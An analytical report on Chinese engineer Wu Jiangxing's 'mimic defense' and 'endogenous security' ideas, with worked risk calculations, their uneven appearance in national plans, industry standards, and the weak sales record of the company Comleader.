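# Wu Jiangxing's influence on Chinese cybersecurity and AI security policy and institutions

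## What do Wu Jiangxing's "endogenous security" and "mimic defense" mean?

Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), born in 1953, is a Chinese engineer who works on telecommunications, computer architecture and network security. He joined the People's Liberation Army at 16 and became known for the HJD04, a telephone exchange that his team finished in 1991 by designing it as a computer that could place calls. It was China's first large digital exchange, according to the newspaper profile *科技创新，弯道超车不如换道冲锋* (张, 2024). Wu became director of the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological Research Center in 1993 and still held the post at the time of the profile. He entered the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2003 and ran the army's Information Engineering University until 2013. He has also held positions close to state research funding. The biography in Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Wu Jiangxing*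 (2023) lists him as vice-chair of two expert groups in the 863 Program, the national plan for high-technology research.

Since 2013 Wu has promoted a way of protecting digital systems that he calls mimic defense (拟态防御). Such a system runs several differently built versions of the same component, compares their outputs, and keeps changing which versions are in use. Mimic defense is based on a wider idea, endogenous security (内生安全, *neisheng anquan*), which means security that comes from a system's own structure and does not depend on knowing its flaws or the attack in advance. The word "mimic" refers to an octopus. *做网络空间游戏规则的改变者*, a report by 黎 and 杨 for the state news agency Xinhua, traces the idea to a 2008 video of the animal changing its shape. The video led Wu first to "mimic computing", in which a machine rearranges its own structure to suit the task, and then to mimic defense.

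### Wu's argument

Wu (2022) writes in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* that every piece of hardware or software has side effects and "dark functions" besides the function its designers intended. He calls these endogenous security problems. The narrow sense of the term covers accidents, such as programming flaws and natural failures, while the general sense also includes anything deliberately hidden from the user, especially backdoors.

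Nobody can remove them all, for reasons Wu sets out more fully in a companion article, *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace* (Wu, 2022). Designers of complex systems make mistakes, and no known method can check such a system exhaustively. No country or company makes every part of its own supply chain, so good management cannot keep every backdoor out. This last reason matters politically because the Chinese government wants technology free of foreign control, and Wu thinks complete independence is almost impossible for any one country to reach.

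Wu also argues that the usual defenses need prior knowledge. An antivirus program needs a description of the virus, and a patch needs a flaw that somebody has found. Defenders have neither when an attack uses an unreported flaw. Adding another security product brings in more code with its own flaws, and Wu calls the question of whether the added components are themselves secure the "soul question". He applies it to trusted computing, a rival Chinese approach that checks a system's integrity from a trusted hardware root upward, by asking who vouches for the root. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security product from the American company CrowdStrike knocked out computers around the world. Wu's team cites this as a warning in *网络安全战略与方法发展现状、趋势及展望* (邬, 季 and colleagues, 2025).

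Wu therefore concludes that the protection has to come from the structure. He compares this to innate immunity in vertebrates, which clears most invaders without first identifying them.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion needs more support than he gives it. Even if patching will never catch every flaw, it is unclear whether building a second and third version of a system adds more safety than spending the same money on finding flaws or recovering quickly after a break-in. American and European governments have leaned towards recovery, which they call cyber resilience. Wu and colleagues object that resilience methods only start to work once a malfunction is noticeable, while an attack through an unknown flaw may give no sign. This is a fair argument for comparing the outputs of different versions, but whether the comparison is worth the expense depends on how the system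 works.

### One request through the system

Mimic defense is built on an architecture called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), which uses several versions of a system (redundancy) that are built differently (heterogeneous) and rotated over time (dynamic). *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) divides the architecture into five parts, which are easiest to understand by following a request, such as a customer's request to see an account page.

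An input agent receives the request and copies it to every executor online. The executors are the versions, each able to produce the account page, but they may differ in processor, operating system, database or server software. A scheduler has chosen the online executors, three in this example, from a larger pool. Each processes its copy independently. An arbiter then compares the three pages and passes on the one that satisfies its rule, usually a majority vote.

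*A Review of Endogenous Security Research* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) gives an example in which a malicious request exploits a flaw that only the third executor has. The first two executors return the ordinary page and the third returns something else. The arbiter discards the third output and reports the mismatch, and the scheduler replaces the third executor with another from the pool. The removed executor is then cleaned or rebuilt. None of this requires knowing what the flaw was, or even whether an attacker or a failing memory chip caused the mismatch. If too few outputs agree, the system in Wu's design changes its voting rule or swaps executors and tries again until enough outputs match.

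Mimic defense can fail when one attack makes several executors give the same wrong output. The flaw that allows this is a common-mode vulnerability, and Wu calls a successful attack of this kind a "common-mode escape".

### What Wu added to older designs

Wu acknowledges that voting among unlike machines is an old idea. He takes it from the "dissimilar redundant structure" that engineers devised for flight controllers in the 1970s. N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, is a closely related method. These designs handle random faults well, but Wu argues that they become less effective against a patient attacker. Because the versions never change, the attacker can keep probing, and any attack that worked once will work again.

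Other researchers had already used fault tolerance to defend against intruders. 罗, 仝 and colleagues (2016), in *拟态防御技术*, a survey that Wu co-wrote, date this "intrusion tolerance" from the 1980s and say that it faded after some twenty years, probably because redundancy and voting cost too much. Its successor was moving target defense, which a United States federal research plan singled out in 2011. *移动目标防御技术研究进展* (2016) defines it as continually changing the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, to confuse the attacker and raise the cost of an attack. 罗 and colleagues object that such a system is still a single system at any given moment, which leaves it with no second output to check the first against.

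Wu joined the two lines of work. In DHR, disagreement among the executors triggers the rotation, which makes what the attacker has learned outdated. This is an addition, but a smaller one than the "disruptive" original invention he described to Zhang, because some intrusion-tolerant systems, such as SITAR, already combined voting with the detection of internal errors. Wu's purpose for the design is more distinctive, as he wants to build a dependable system from untrusted parts, including foreign ones.

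### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and describe no actual product. Suppose that an attacker can compromise any one executor with probability p = 0.1, and that success against one makes success against another neither likelier nor less likely. With three executors and a majority rule, the attacker needs at least two. The chance of getting them is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ = 0.028,

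or 2.8%, against 10% for a single version. It is an upper bound on a successful attack, since the two compromised executors must also return the same wrong output. If they differ, the arbiter finds no majority and the attacker has at most caused a delay.

If a common-mode vulnerability is also present in every executor, and the attacker can use it with probability 0.05, the attack fails only if both routes fail. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.972), or about 7.7%, against three executors and 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 14.5%, against a single version.

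| Executors online | Separate flaws only | With a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Going from one version to three cuts the risk by a factor of 3.6 without the shared flaw, but by a factor of less than two with it. With the flaw, two more executors reduce the risk only slightly, and no number of them will push it below 5%.

The argument therefore depends on the executors failing independently. Wu partly acknowledges this in the axiom on which DHR rests, that people who do the same task separately rarely all make the same mistake. He attaches two conditions, that each person usually succeeds and that nobody colludes. The first means that p must stay below one half, since above that a majority of three is more likely to be wrong than a single executor. A shared flaw breaks the second, and ordinary design choices can introduce one.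 Liu and colleagues point out that designers often choose a single protocol or a uniform set of hardware and software because it is simpler and cheaper to run. Two servers with different operating systems may still use the same encryption library.

Wu also makes a mathematical argument, modeled on Claude Shannon's proof in the 1940s that redundancy can make errors on a noisy line arbitrarily rare, provided the sender stays below the line's capacity. Wu treats attacks as noise and executors as parallel lines, and derives a similar theorem: with enough executors, the probability of a wrong output becomes arbitrarily small. However, Shannon's theorem assumes random noise and a line without memory, while attackers choose their moment and remember what worked. Wu answers that feedback and rotation erase this memory, so engineers can treat attacks as random. Even if he is right, the theorem shows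 only that a suitable arrangement exists, not that three operating systems on the market are different enough to form one.

Simulations do not settle the matter either. Fu and colleagues modeled a pool of 50 executors with ten flaws each, five online at a time. Under ordinary DHR, 590 attacks succeeded, but only 36 of them still worked after the next rotation. Successes fell to 47 when the scheduler chose executors by their record of past errors and avoided repeating the same overlaps. Rotation and careful selection both helped, but the team assigned flaws at random, so executors shared them only by chance. The simulation therefore does not address the more important question of how often real products share a flaw.

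Wu has several replies to the problem of common-mode flaws. In the companion article, he says that an escape does not last, because any executor that still disagrees will trigger a replacement. The attacker must also coordinate attacks on several unsynchronized executors, and may need different methods to exploit the same flaw if one executor sits behind a firewall and another in a sandbox. Rotation therefore lets designers accept some overlap between versions. These replies are much stronger when two of three executors are compromised than when all three agree on the wrong answer. In the second case, the arbiter has no disagreement to detect, and only a rotation triggered some other way, to a version without the flaw, would help.

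Wu concedes that DHR does not have the desired effect when a flaw sits in the application software itself and works in every environment. Engineers must then find and block the flaw by other means, which brings back some of the dependence on prior knowledge that the design was meant to end. It also means that the statement in his other article that attacks through unknown flaws are "ineffective in principle" can hold only for flaws that the executors do not share. 沈 (2026), in *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会举行*, reports that the organizers of the ninth international mimic-defense contest in Nanjing made common-mode vulnerabilities, which are flaws that executors share, one of its new test areas.

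### The other costs

Building and running multiple versions adds cost. Fu and colleagues divide it into the one-time cost of every executor in the pool, the running cost of those online, the cost of each switch, and the cost of cleaning. Liu and colleagues list finding enough suitable executors and balancing redundancy against maintenance costs among the unsolved problems. Wu says the extra cost is less than 20%, though he adds that the figure depends heavily on how many of a system's functions are protected. He is comparing against the market price of similar high-reliability products, which are presumably expensive already, so a buyer who now runs a single cheap server should expect a larger increase.

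Comparison also takes time, since the arbiter must wait for enough outputs before it can release one. *MNOS* (2017) reports experiments on a mimic version of the software that controls a network's switches, in which the design made successful attacks less likely and added only a limited delay.

The arbiter poses a harder problem, because whoever controls it chooses the output, no matter how many uncompromised executors there are. The input agent and the scheduler are exposed in a similar way. Wu's own soul question applies to his design here, and he doesn't answer it directly. A possible reply is that an arbiter is small, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than an operating system. That is plausible when outputs are short and exact, but less so for web pages, where two uncompromised executors may format the same answer differently and the arbiter needs extra code to ignore the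 difference.

Voting also protects the correctness of an answer better than it protects a secret. A compromised executor that sends the right page to the arbiter and a copy of the customer's data somewhere else may never be outvoted. Liu and colleagues note that DHR cannot currently guarantee the confidentiality of transmitted data, and they want researchers to combine it with encryption. Wu likewise says DHR cannot stop attacks that use stolen certificates, cracked passwords or serious flaws in the communication protocol.

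### Three meanings of *neisheng anquan*

The Chinese phrase for "endogenous security" covers more than the DHR architecture, partly because of how Wu defines it. He defines it as security that comes from a system's internal factors, such as its architecture or algorithms, and insists that DHR is "just one type" of it. Yet he also expects an endogenous security system to have heterogeneity, redundancy, dynamics, adjudication and feedback control, which is very nearly a description of DHR. In his circle, the term developed around mimic defense. The 2016 survey by 罗 and colleagues calls mimic defense an "endogenous" security architecture in passing. The phrase then appeared in the subtitle of Wu's 2018 book on mimic defense and in the main title of his 2020 book. *我国在新一代通信网内生安全领域取得多项新成果* (苏 and 姬, 2026) reports that he published a volume on the philosophy and mathematical principles of endogenous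 security in December 2026.

Other people use *neisheng anquan* for any security that is built in from the start. In *面向未来网络的高可信内生安全体系研究*, 何, 段 and colleagues (2023) at the state-owned operator China Telecom use it for a network whose security framework and architecture are designed together. Their summary includes forecasting, detection and recovery, but not voting among unlike versions. The security company Qi An Xin also uses the phrase for built-in protection. It is unclear who first used it in this looser way. Wu's circle does so too. 邬 and colleagues describe a general shift from bolted-on products to "endogenous" security, by which they mean little more than considering security at the design stage. The phrase alone is therefore poor evidence of Wu's influence, though it is much better evidence when it appears with "mimic defense" or "dynamic heterogeneous redundancy".

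In writing on artificial intelligence, the phrase can refer to the danger instead of the protection. In a chapter of *AI Security*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "AI intrinsic security" to mean weaknesses in an AI system's own data, framework, algorithm, model or operation. "Intrinsic" is a common English rendering of *neisheng*. This usage is close to Wu's endogenous security *problem* and nearly the opposite of what he means by endogenous security. Fang Binxing, a co-author and, like Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was using the term this way by 2025, but the chapter does not show whether he was the first.

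## How far have his terms and proposals entered Chinese policy?

The Chinese government makes much of its technology policy through plans. A national five-year plan sets the broad aims, and the State Council (China's cabinet) and the ministries then issue plans for particular sectors. The plans are not laws, but officials use them to decide which technologies to favor when they write rules, award research money or choose pilot projects, so even a brief mention of a technology is valuable.

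Wu's terms appear in these documents less often than his writing suggests. Of four national plans on digital technology for 2021 to 2025, one mentions mimic defense in half a sentence, and none contains the phrase "endogenous security". The two terms appear together only in an earlier draft, which may never have taken effect.

### The draft of July 2021

That draft is the *Open Solicitation of Opinions on the Three-Year Action Plan* from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications. MIIT's cybersecurity bureau published the text on July 12, 2021, and gave the public four days to comment. It is unclear whether a final version followed.

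The ministry wanted the cybersecurity industry to exceed 250 billion yuan (about $38 billion) by 2023, and it listed dozens of technologies that companies should develop. Endogenous security is among the products for 5G, cloud computing and AI, along with "native security", intelligent orchestration, dynamic access control and trusted computing. Mimic defense is listed separately under "active" defense, with deception defense, which plants decoys for intruders, and threat hunting, in which analysts search a network for intruders already inside.

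A drafter who was following Wu closely would have put mimic defense and endogenous security together, since Wu considers the first the main way to achieve the second. A passage on 5G suggests that the ministry meant something looser by endogenous security. There the ministry expects 5G's "endogenous security capabilities" to improve through products such as container security, which isolates programs that share a machine, and micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small zones with their own access rules. Neither technique compares the outputs of different versions, as mimic defense does. Threat hunting also fits poorly with mimic defense, because it relies on analysts recognizing the traces of an attack, and Wu wants a defense that works without such knowledge. The draft reads like a catalog of nearly everything the industry was selling or hoped to sell, including Wu's ideas.

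### The plans for 2021–2025

In November 2021 the same ministry issued five-year plans for communications, *“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划*, and for software, *“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划*. Neither contains either of Wu's terms, though in both the ministry evidently asks for built-in security in other words. The omission is more surprising in the communications plan, because Wu made his name in telephone exchanges. In that plan the ministry asks for industrial equipment with "embedded security functions" (内嵌安全功能) and lists source-code testing and the analysis of heavy network traffic as technologies to work on. In the software plan it borrows a phrase from safety engineering, calling for greater "intrinsic safety" (本质安全) in industrial control systems.

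In December 2021, the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Communist Party body, issued the national plan for informatization, *“十四五”国家信息化规划*, according to a notice from China's internet regulator. The published text also lacks both terms, but it is abridged, and they could appear in the part that the commission withheld. The security technologies it lists are advanced threat protection, early warning and "situational awareness", a running picture of what is happening across a network. These mostly help defenders spot attacks, which Wu thinks defenders cannot rely on being able to do.

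The exception is the *14th Five Year Plan for the Development of Digital Economy* (“十四五”数字经济发展规划), in which the State Council undertakes to "promote the application of cybersecurity technologies such as mimic defense and data encryption" (促进拟态防御、数据加密等网络安全技术应用). The commitment appears in the section on network protection. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reported at the time that the State Council issued the plan in January 2022. UNEP's entry for the plan in a United Nations database of environmental law lists it as a policy and as China's first national-level special plan in the field.

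This clause must be the source of a statement in the 2025 article by Wu's team (邬 and colleagues) that national policy promotes mimic defense. They repeat the clause almost word for word, then add their own claim that it brings a "qualitative leap" in protection. They also say that China is giving priority to research on endogenous security, alongside quantum-resistant cryptography and other subjects. Nothing in the digital economy plan matches this, but they also cite the 2021–2025 plan for science and technology innovation, which may be the source.

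| Document | Issuer | Date | Mimic defense | Endogenous security | "Secure and controllable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT draft for the cybersecurity industry | Ministry | July 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communications plan | Ministry | November 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Software plan | Ministry | November 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Informatization plan | Party commission | December 2021 | No | No | Yes |
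| Digital economy plan | State Council | January 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |

The State Council's sentence gives mimic defense surprising prominence by naming it alongside encryption as one of its two examples. Encryption protects almost every online payment, whereas mimic defense was still a specialist product. But the sentence sets no target, deadline or budget, and it makes no agency responsible. In the same paragraph, the State Council tells officials to enforce an existing requirement that operators plan, build and run security measures together with the systems they protect. Operators can be penalized for ignoring that requirement, but they break no rule by ignoring mimic defense.

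Even so, the clause is better evidence of Wu's influence than the looser phrase "endogenous security" would be, since an official who writes "mimic defense" into a plan almost certainly has Wu's research program in mind. The clause does not show how the term got into the plan. Wu may have advised the drafters, or they may have taken the term from the ministry's list from six months earlier.

These plans all ran to 2025, so they do not show whether the plans for 2026 to 2030 still include mimic defense.

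### What Wu proposed in 2025

In 2025, Wu wanted much more from policy than the mention in the State Council's plan three years earlier. The 2025 article appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. In it, Wu's team complain that China has been slow to move responsibility for security from the users of digital products to their makers. They add that most Chinese security standards are recommendations with little binding force. These complaints suggest that they did not think policy had already taken up their program.

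Their main proposal is a law on "manufacturing-side" cybersecurity. It would make manufacturers responsible for security from design through after-sales service, set compulsory standards, and punish violations with fines or limits on market access. A second proposal would create a "trust label" for products that meet the standards. Certification bodies would award the label and review it regularly, and government buyers would give labeled products priority. Products without proof of the required quality would be kept out of critical infrastructure, including energy, finance, transport and the defense industry.

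The team also want large demonstration projects in a few key industries, backed by a national research fund for endogenous security. They call for a supply chain that is self-reliant and diverse.

Wu's team openly borrow much of this from abroad. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for shifting responsibility to the organizations most able to bear it. In April and October that year, American agencies and their foreign partners published guidance on "secure by design" and "secure by default" products. A maker of secure-by-design products treats its customers' security as a core business goal, and a secure-by-default product is safe to use out of the box, with no extra cost or configuration. Wu's team adopt the secure-by-default idea almost word for word as a quality requirement for China. Their label resembles one that the American communications regulator approved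 in March 2024 for internet-connected devices, which includes details such as how long the maker will support the product.

The model for the law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which was published in November 2024 and took effect the following month. The Act set a September 2026 deadline for manufacturers to start reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, digital products must meet its security requirements before they can enter the EU market. Wu's team praises the Act for making security mandatory rather than optional.

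They are less impressed by the engineering behind the Western policies because, in their view, secure by design still amounts to having fewer flaws and patching them sooner, which leaves products open to undiscovered flaws. They therefore propose keeping the legal mechanisms but changing what those mechanisms enforce. They would base both the law and the label on what they call the "white-box test gold standard" of endogenous security, in addition to ordinary code analysis and penetration testing.

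This test is the most original part of the package and the least explained. In general usage, a white-box test is one in which the testers can see how a product works inside. The article does not describe the procedure, the pass mark or who would run it. If testers plant a flaw in one executor and check that the arbiter outvotes it, a mimic product should pass easily, because it is designed to stop that attack. Such a test would reveal little about common-mode vulnerabilities. A conventional product with a single, carefully written version might fail it and still be safer in use. The choice of test could therefore make a general law on product security favour Wu's architecture in practice.

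It is unclear whether the government has since adopted any of the four proposals in the form that Wu's team gave them. Several had official precedents. In the 2021 communications plan, MIIT had already promised to study security labels for internet-connected devices, certify the security of suppliers, and run pilot projects for new security technology. The State Council had also called for more diverse supplies of key products. A Chinese security label would therefore be weak evidence that officials had listened to Wu, while a legal requirement to pass his white-box test would be strong evidence.

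### Trusted parts or untrusted ones

Another aim, "secure and controllable" (安全可控), is much better established and appears in all four plans, as the last column of the table above shows. It means that important technology should be safe from attack and free of foreign control. The State Council applies it to the country's digital infrastructure as a whole, and MIIT makes it a basic principle of both the communications and the software plan.

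In practice the aim leads to domestic substitution, which means replacing foreign chips, operating systems and databases with Chinese ones. Much of this effort is officially called "IT application innovation" (信息技术应用创新). In the software plan, MIIT describes it as making software, hardware, applications and services compatible with one another, testing the results and then using them on a large scale in key sectors.

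Wu shares the worry about foreign backdoors behind domestic substitution, but he wants to manage with untrusted parts rather than replace them with ones China can trust. Taken literally, his argument weakens the case for substitution, because there is less reason to pay for a Chinese processor if voting can neutralize a backdoor in a foreign one.

Wu does not draw this conclusion, and he does not yet have to, because the two aims can support each other while substitution is still under way. A new Chinese database probably has more undiscovered faults than an established foreign one. If it runs as one executor beside foreign products, they can outvote its errors while its developers learn from those errors. It also adds a new version, and every mimic system needs several. Wu's team counts China's industrial base, which runs from chip design to application software, among the country's advantages.

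Substitution becomes a problem for mimic defense as it nears completion, because a mimic system must then draw all its executors from Chinese products, which may differ less than their brand names suggest. MIIT notes in its software plan that most basic software derives from open-source projects, and two Chinese operating systems that share the Linux kernel also share its flaws. In the informatization plan, the Party commission wants processors and operating systems to develop in step, with common interfaces between hardware and software. Common interfaces would help Wu, since all executors must accept the same requests, but developing each processor with a particular operating system could leave him fewer combinations to choose from.

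The earlier worked example, again only illustrative, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a buyer replaces a mixed set of executors with Chinese ones. Each is harder to compromise because no foreign supplier has hidden anything in it, and the attacker's chance of success through its separate flaws falls from 10% to 5%. But the new executors have more code in common, so the chance of a usable shared flaw rises from 5% to 10%. The attacker's overall chance against a system that runs a single version stays at 14.5%. Against a mimic system with three executors and a majority vote, it rises from 7.7% to 10.7%.

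Wu's fourth proposal looks like an attempt to make the supply chain both "self-reliant and controllable" and diverse. The call for diversity also has an American precedent, since his team cite a White House order on supply chains that treats dependence on too few suppliers or regions as a risk. Yet the measures they list are a system for tracing products, strict certification of suppliers, and more research spending on chips, operating systems and databases. These all serve trust or self-reliance, but none funds a second or third independent design, and strict certification may well reduce the number of suppliers.

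The State Council's call for diverse supplies is meant to protect industry from shocks, so it does not ensure the different versions that mimic defense needs. Two factories that make the same chip make a country's supply more secure, but their chips count as only one version for mimic defense.

### The standing of trusted computing

Trusted computing fits more easily with domestic substitution. Wu's team date Chinese research on it to 1992 and count it and endogenous security as two distinctively Chinese approaches. Its first stage used redundant backups to cope with faults, an approach close to Wu's own starting point. The second used a hardware chip as the root of trust. The current version, "trusted computing 3.0", uses cryptography to check a system while it runs and reject anything that does not belong. Its supporters call this "active immunity", a term borrowed from biology, which Wu's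 school also draws on.

A trusted computing system needs a single chain of components that China controls, from the chip up to the applications, which is roughly what domestic substitution is meant to build. It does not need three rival operating systems. Its weakness is that a check for unauthorized changes will not find a flaw that was already in a component when its maker approved it. Mimic defense might catch an attack through that flaw if the other executors do not share it. The two approaches could in principle work together, with trusted hardware protecting the arbiter, but they compete for the same budgets and official attention.

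Trusted computing has no clear lead over mimic defense in the national plans. In the July 2021 draft, MIIT mentions trusted computing several times, including for data sharing, and also mentions "active immunity", but it mentions mimic defense only once. In the digital economy plan, the State Council mentions mimic defense but not trusted computing.

Trusted computing's main advantage over mimic defense is its place in the rules that operators have to follow. China requires operators to grade their systems by importance and protect them accordingly. The scheme's baseline national standard, GB/T 22239-2019, includes verification from a trusted root at each of the four grades for which it gives detailed requirements. The standard says only that operators "may" do this, so it is not strictly required, but every operator and assessor who works through the requirements encounters trusted computing,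 year after year. A clause in a five-year plan cannot give mimic defense the same regular exposure.

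## Which laboratories, standards and products carry mimic defense?

Mimic defense has no regular place in the rules that operators follow, so its spread depends on the people and institutions that support it. Most of them are in Zhengzhou, where Wu built his career at an army university, and Nanjing, where a civilian laboratory now does much of the promotion.

### Zhengzhou and Nanjing

The national research center that Wu took over in 1993 is part of the PLA Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, which is known for research on information warfare. The university's researchers have sometimes used the name Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which hides the military connection. A list of institutions publishing on mimic defense that includes both names therefore counts the same institution twice.

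Jiangsu province and the city of Nanjing set up the newer Purple Mountain Laboratories in 2018 to work on communication networks and their security. Its director, You Xiaohu, wants mimic defense and related techniques at the core of next-generation networks. The laboratory and Wu's center share people. Ji Xinsheng, the center's chief engineer and a co-author of Wu's 2025 article, presented a report on 6G security at the laboratory's conference in December 2026, and Wu released his new book there. The laboratory probably makes the technology easier to sell, since a carmaker or a foreign researcher may hesitate to deal with an army university.

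Nanjing also has a stake in the technology. 沈 (2026) reports in *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会将于12月初举行* that at a November press briefing, an official from the city's science bureau presented the program for the endogenous security conference, and an official from its internet office presented the mimic-defense contest. The organizers described both events as part of an effort by Jiangsu and Nanjing to build new industries in the age of AI.

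Endogenous security predates the laboratory, which was founded in 2018, although 苏 and 姬 write that the idea originated there, perhaps out of local pride. Wu had been promoting mimic defense since 2013, and his team cite his 2016 paper on the subject. The survey he co-wrote that year already called the design endogenous. The laboratory can fairly claim later applications, such as the work on 6G.

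沈 reports that some of that later work concerns testing, and that at the conference the laboratory showed a platform that reproduces a satellite internet network indoors. Engineers can inject combinations of faults and attacks, rearrange all the links within seconds and measure how well the network keeps running. The platform could be useful well beyond mimic defense, because the tests do not require a network to have several executors.

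### Standards that nobody has to follow

By early 2025, Wu's team counted more than 20 proposals for industry standards on mimic equipment, of which 11 were in force and three had reached the approval stage.

Published standards for mimic defense include YD/T 4223-2023, *General Technical Guidelines for Devices Supporting Mimic Defense Functions*; YD/T 4224-2023, *Technical Requirements for Web Servers Supporting Mimic Defense Function*; and YD/T 4965-2024, *Technical requirements and testing methods for cloud components supporting mimicry defense*.

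The prefix YD marks a telecommunications standard from MIIT, and the T means that the standard is a recommendation. Since 2018 Chinese law has reserved compulsory standards for the national level, so no industry standard can require anyone to build or buy a mimic product. GB/T 22239, the baseline standard that regularly exposes organizations to trusted computing, is also formally a recommendation, but unlike the mimic standards it is backed by a compulsory grading scheme.

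The standards are still useful to sellers. A ministry that wants a mimic web server can cite the standard's number in its tender, and the winning bidder must then meet it. A shared definition also makes it harder to pass off an ordinary server as a mimic one. However, having the required parts is weak evidence that a product is safe, because its executors may still share a flaw.

The standards Wu's team counts are all industry standards, and it is unclear whether a national or international standard has followed. At the December 2026 conference, Meng Dan, vice-chair of China's learned society for cybersecurity, still spoke of helping standards take shape gradually.

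### From prototype to sale

Wu's team says years of development have produced mimic routers, switches, domain name servers, web servers, storage systems and security gateways. The team reports that more than 40 products in over 20 categories have passed tests. They list five kinds of test: state evaluations, trials in applications, open international testing, checks on live networks and product-level tests. They don't name the testers, methods or pass marks, or make clear whether every product passed all five kinds. The count could therefore include both products that withstood skilled attacks and products that were only shown to work in a customer's network.

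The best evidence on sales of mimic-defense products comes from Zhuhai Comleader (高凌信息), a Shanghai-listed company that also makes military telephone exchanges, pollution monitors and fraud-detection systems. When it raised money from investors in March 2022, Comleader earmarked 270 million yuan for a mimic-defense platform and 230 million for an "endogenous security" cloud and data center. The total of 500 million yuan is more than twice the company's 2025 revenue.

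高凌信息 (Comleader) says in its *2025年年度报告* (2026) that defense customers have begun to use its mimic switches on a large scale. This is the strongest claim of adoption, but the company gives no numbers, and it removes state secrets from what it publishes. Comleader also leads a research project for Henan province on a cloud platform built from different Chinese components, which it hopes will bring mimic products into wide use in the province's government offices.

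The business looks weaker in the accounts. In June 2026, in a reply to questions about its annual report, 高凌信息 (2026) gave the following figures for its four main lines of business:

| Business | Gross margin, 2025 | Stock at end of 2025 (million yuan) | Share of stock over three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military telecom equipment | 52.4% | 54.2 | 7% |
| Network content security | 30.1% | 33.9 | 13% |
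| Environmental monitoring | 27.3% | 21.9 | 13% |
| Endogenous security | 19.4% | 6.9 | 49% |

Endogenous security has the lowest margin, the smallest stock and by far the largest share of old stock. The stock is only a rough guide to sales, because the company buys these materials mainly for research projects. The company argues that the older parts remain usable, but during 2025 it raised its provision for losses on this stock from 275,000 to 1.7 million yuan. The low margin could mean that customers will not pay much extra for several versions of the same thing, or that small demonstration projects are expensive to run.

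The identifiable mimic orders are small. Comleader shipped equipment worth about 800,000 yuan to a defense customer for a trial and got it back in 2025. It then used the equipment to fill a new 903,000-yuan order and booked the revenue in March 2026. It had already written the equipment down by 96,200 yuan, so it did not expect the sale to cover all its costs. By comparison, its contract with a Guangdong branch of China Mobile to deal with phone cards used in fraud is worth 9.5 million yuan.

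Comleader was building a demonstration "endogenous security" government cloud in Zhengzhou for Songshan Laboratory, but the order fell through and the company wrote off 332,700 yuan of unfinished work. Comleader doesn't explain why the order fell through or why the other equipment was returned, so neither event proves that the technology failed. But both show why trials and demonstration projects shouldn't be counted as deployments.

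Comleader's overall results are a poor measure of mimic defense's commercial performance. The company lost 41.9 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 229 million, but it blames the fall in revenue on the end of a government program against noise pollution. Its subsidiary Xinda Wangyu, which works on mimic systems, lost 17.6 million yuan, down from 56.9 million the year before, and missed its own forecasts. The subsidiary also does other work, including maintenance for a provincial telecom regulator.

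China Mobile and China Telecom are Comleader customers, but the operator contracts that Comleader itemizes are mostly for fraud detection and similar work. Being customers is therefore not evidence that either operator runs mimic equipment. Wu's team says some products have passed checks on live networks, but it doesn't name any operators, and a check can end after a few weeks.

Comleader sees an opportunity in China's October 2025 amendments to its Cybersecurity Law, which raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from one million to ten million yuan and introduced penalties for selling key network equipment without the required certification. Larger fines may well make operators spend more on security, but the provisions the company describes don't favor mimic defense over certified conventional products. Comleader appears to recognize this, since it is also working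 to combine its mimic products with the traditional add-on defenses that Wu criticizes.

### Problems in the products

Technical problems may explain some of the difficulty in selling mimic products. The arbiter sometimes flags ordinary differences between executors as attacks. *基于深度学习的拟态裁决方法研究* (2024) proposes training a neural network on the executors' normal responses so that the arbiter can distinguish harmless differences from attacks. In the paper's experiments, this raised average accuracy by 14.89% over existing methods.

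Fewer false alarms would make mimic products more practical, but engineers cannot check a neural network as thoroughly as a small, simple arbiter. The network also has to learn in advance what normal responses look like, and an attacker may be able to produce a false answer that looks normal enough to pass.

Engineers are also trying to protect the parts around the executors. In April 2026 Comleader and Xinda Wangyu received a patent for protecting the "left bracket" of a mimic system by monitoring its state, according to a notice from 高凌信息 (2026). Comleader calls the boundary around the executors, including the input agent and the arbiter, the "mimic bracket". The left side is presumably where requests come in. The patent suggests that Comleader does not expect voting among the executors to protect the whole system.

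### The car and the agreements

The most prominent new product is a car that Wu and Zu Sijie, a vice-president of the state-owned carmaker SAIC, launched at the December 2026 conference. 苏 and 姬 call it the world's first production car with endogenous security. Guo Hui of IM Motors, SAIC's electric brand, explained how the model uses endogenous security, which is meant to keep the car's core functions running when an attacker exploits an unknown flaw.

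Cars are a sensible place to try mimic defense. Carmakers already duplicate some steering and braking components in case one fails, so making the duplicates different from each other costs less than starting with a single component. A wrong output can also have much worse consequences in a car than on a web page. But the arbiter has very little time to compare answers, and a driver cannot wait while the system cleans an executor.

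It is unclear how much of this the car does, because the launch reports leave out which functions have several executors, how different those executors are and who tested them. Many cars have some security built in, so the claim to be first can hold only if "endogenous security" means DHR here. In that case, a buyer would need to know the number and variety of executors.

The laboratory also signed agreements with eight named organizations and some others. They include Huawei and ZTE, China's two largest makers of telecom equipment, and CICT Mobile, another supplier of mobile networks. 沈 says the purpose is to build an "ecosystem" for secure and resilient networks, from chips to applications. He mentions no order, delivery date or sum of money. The agreements show that large companies are willing to be associated with the technology, though this requires little of them.

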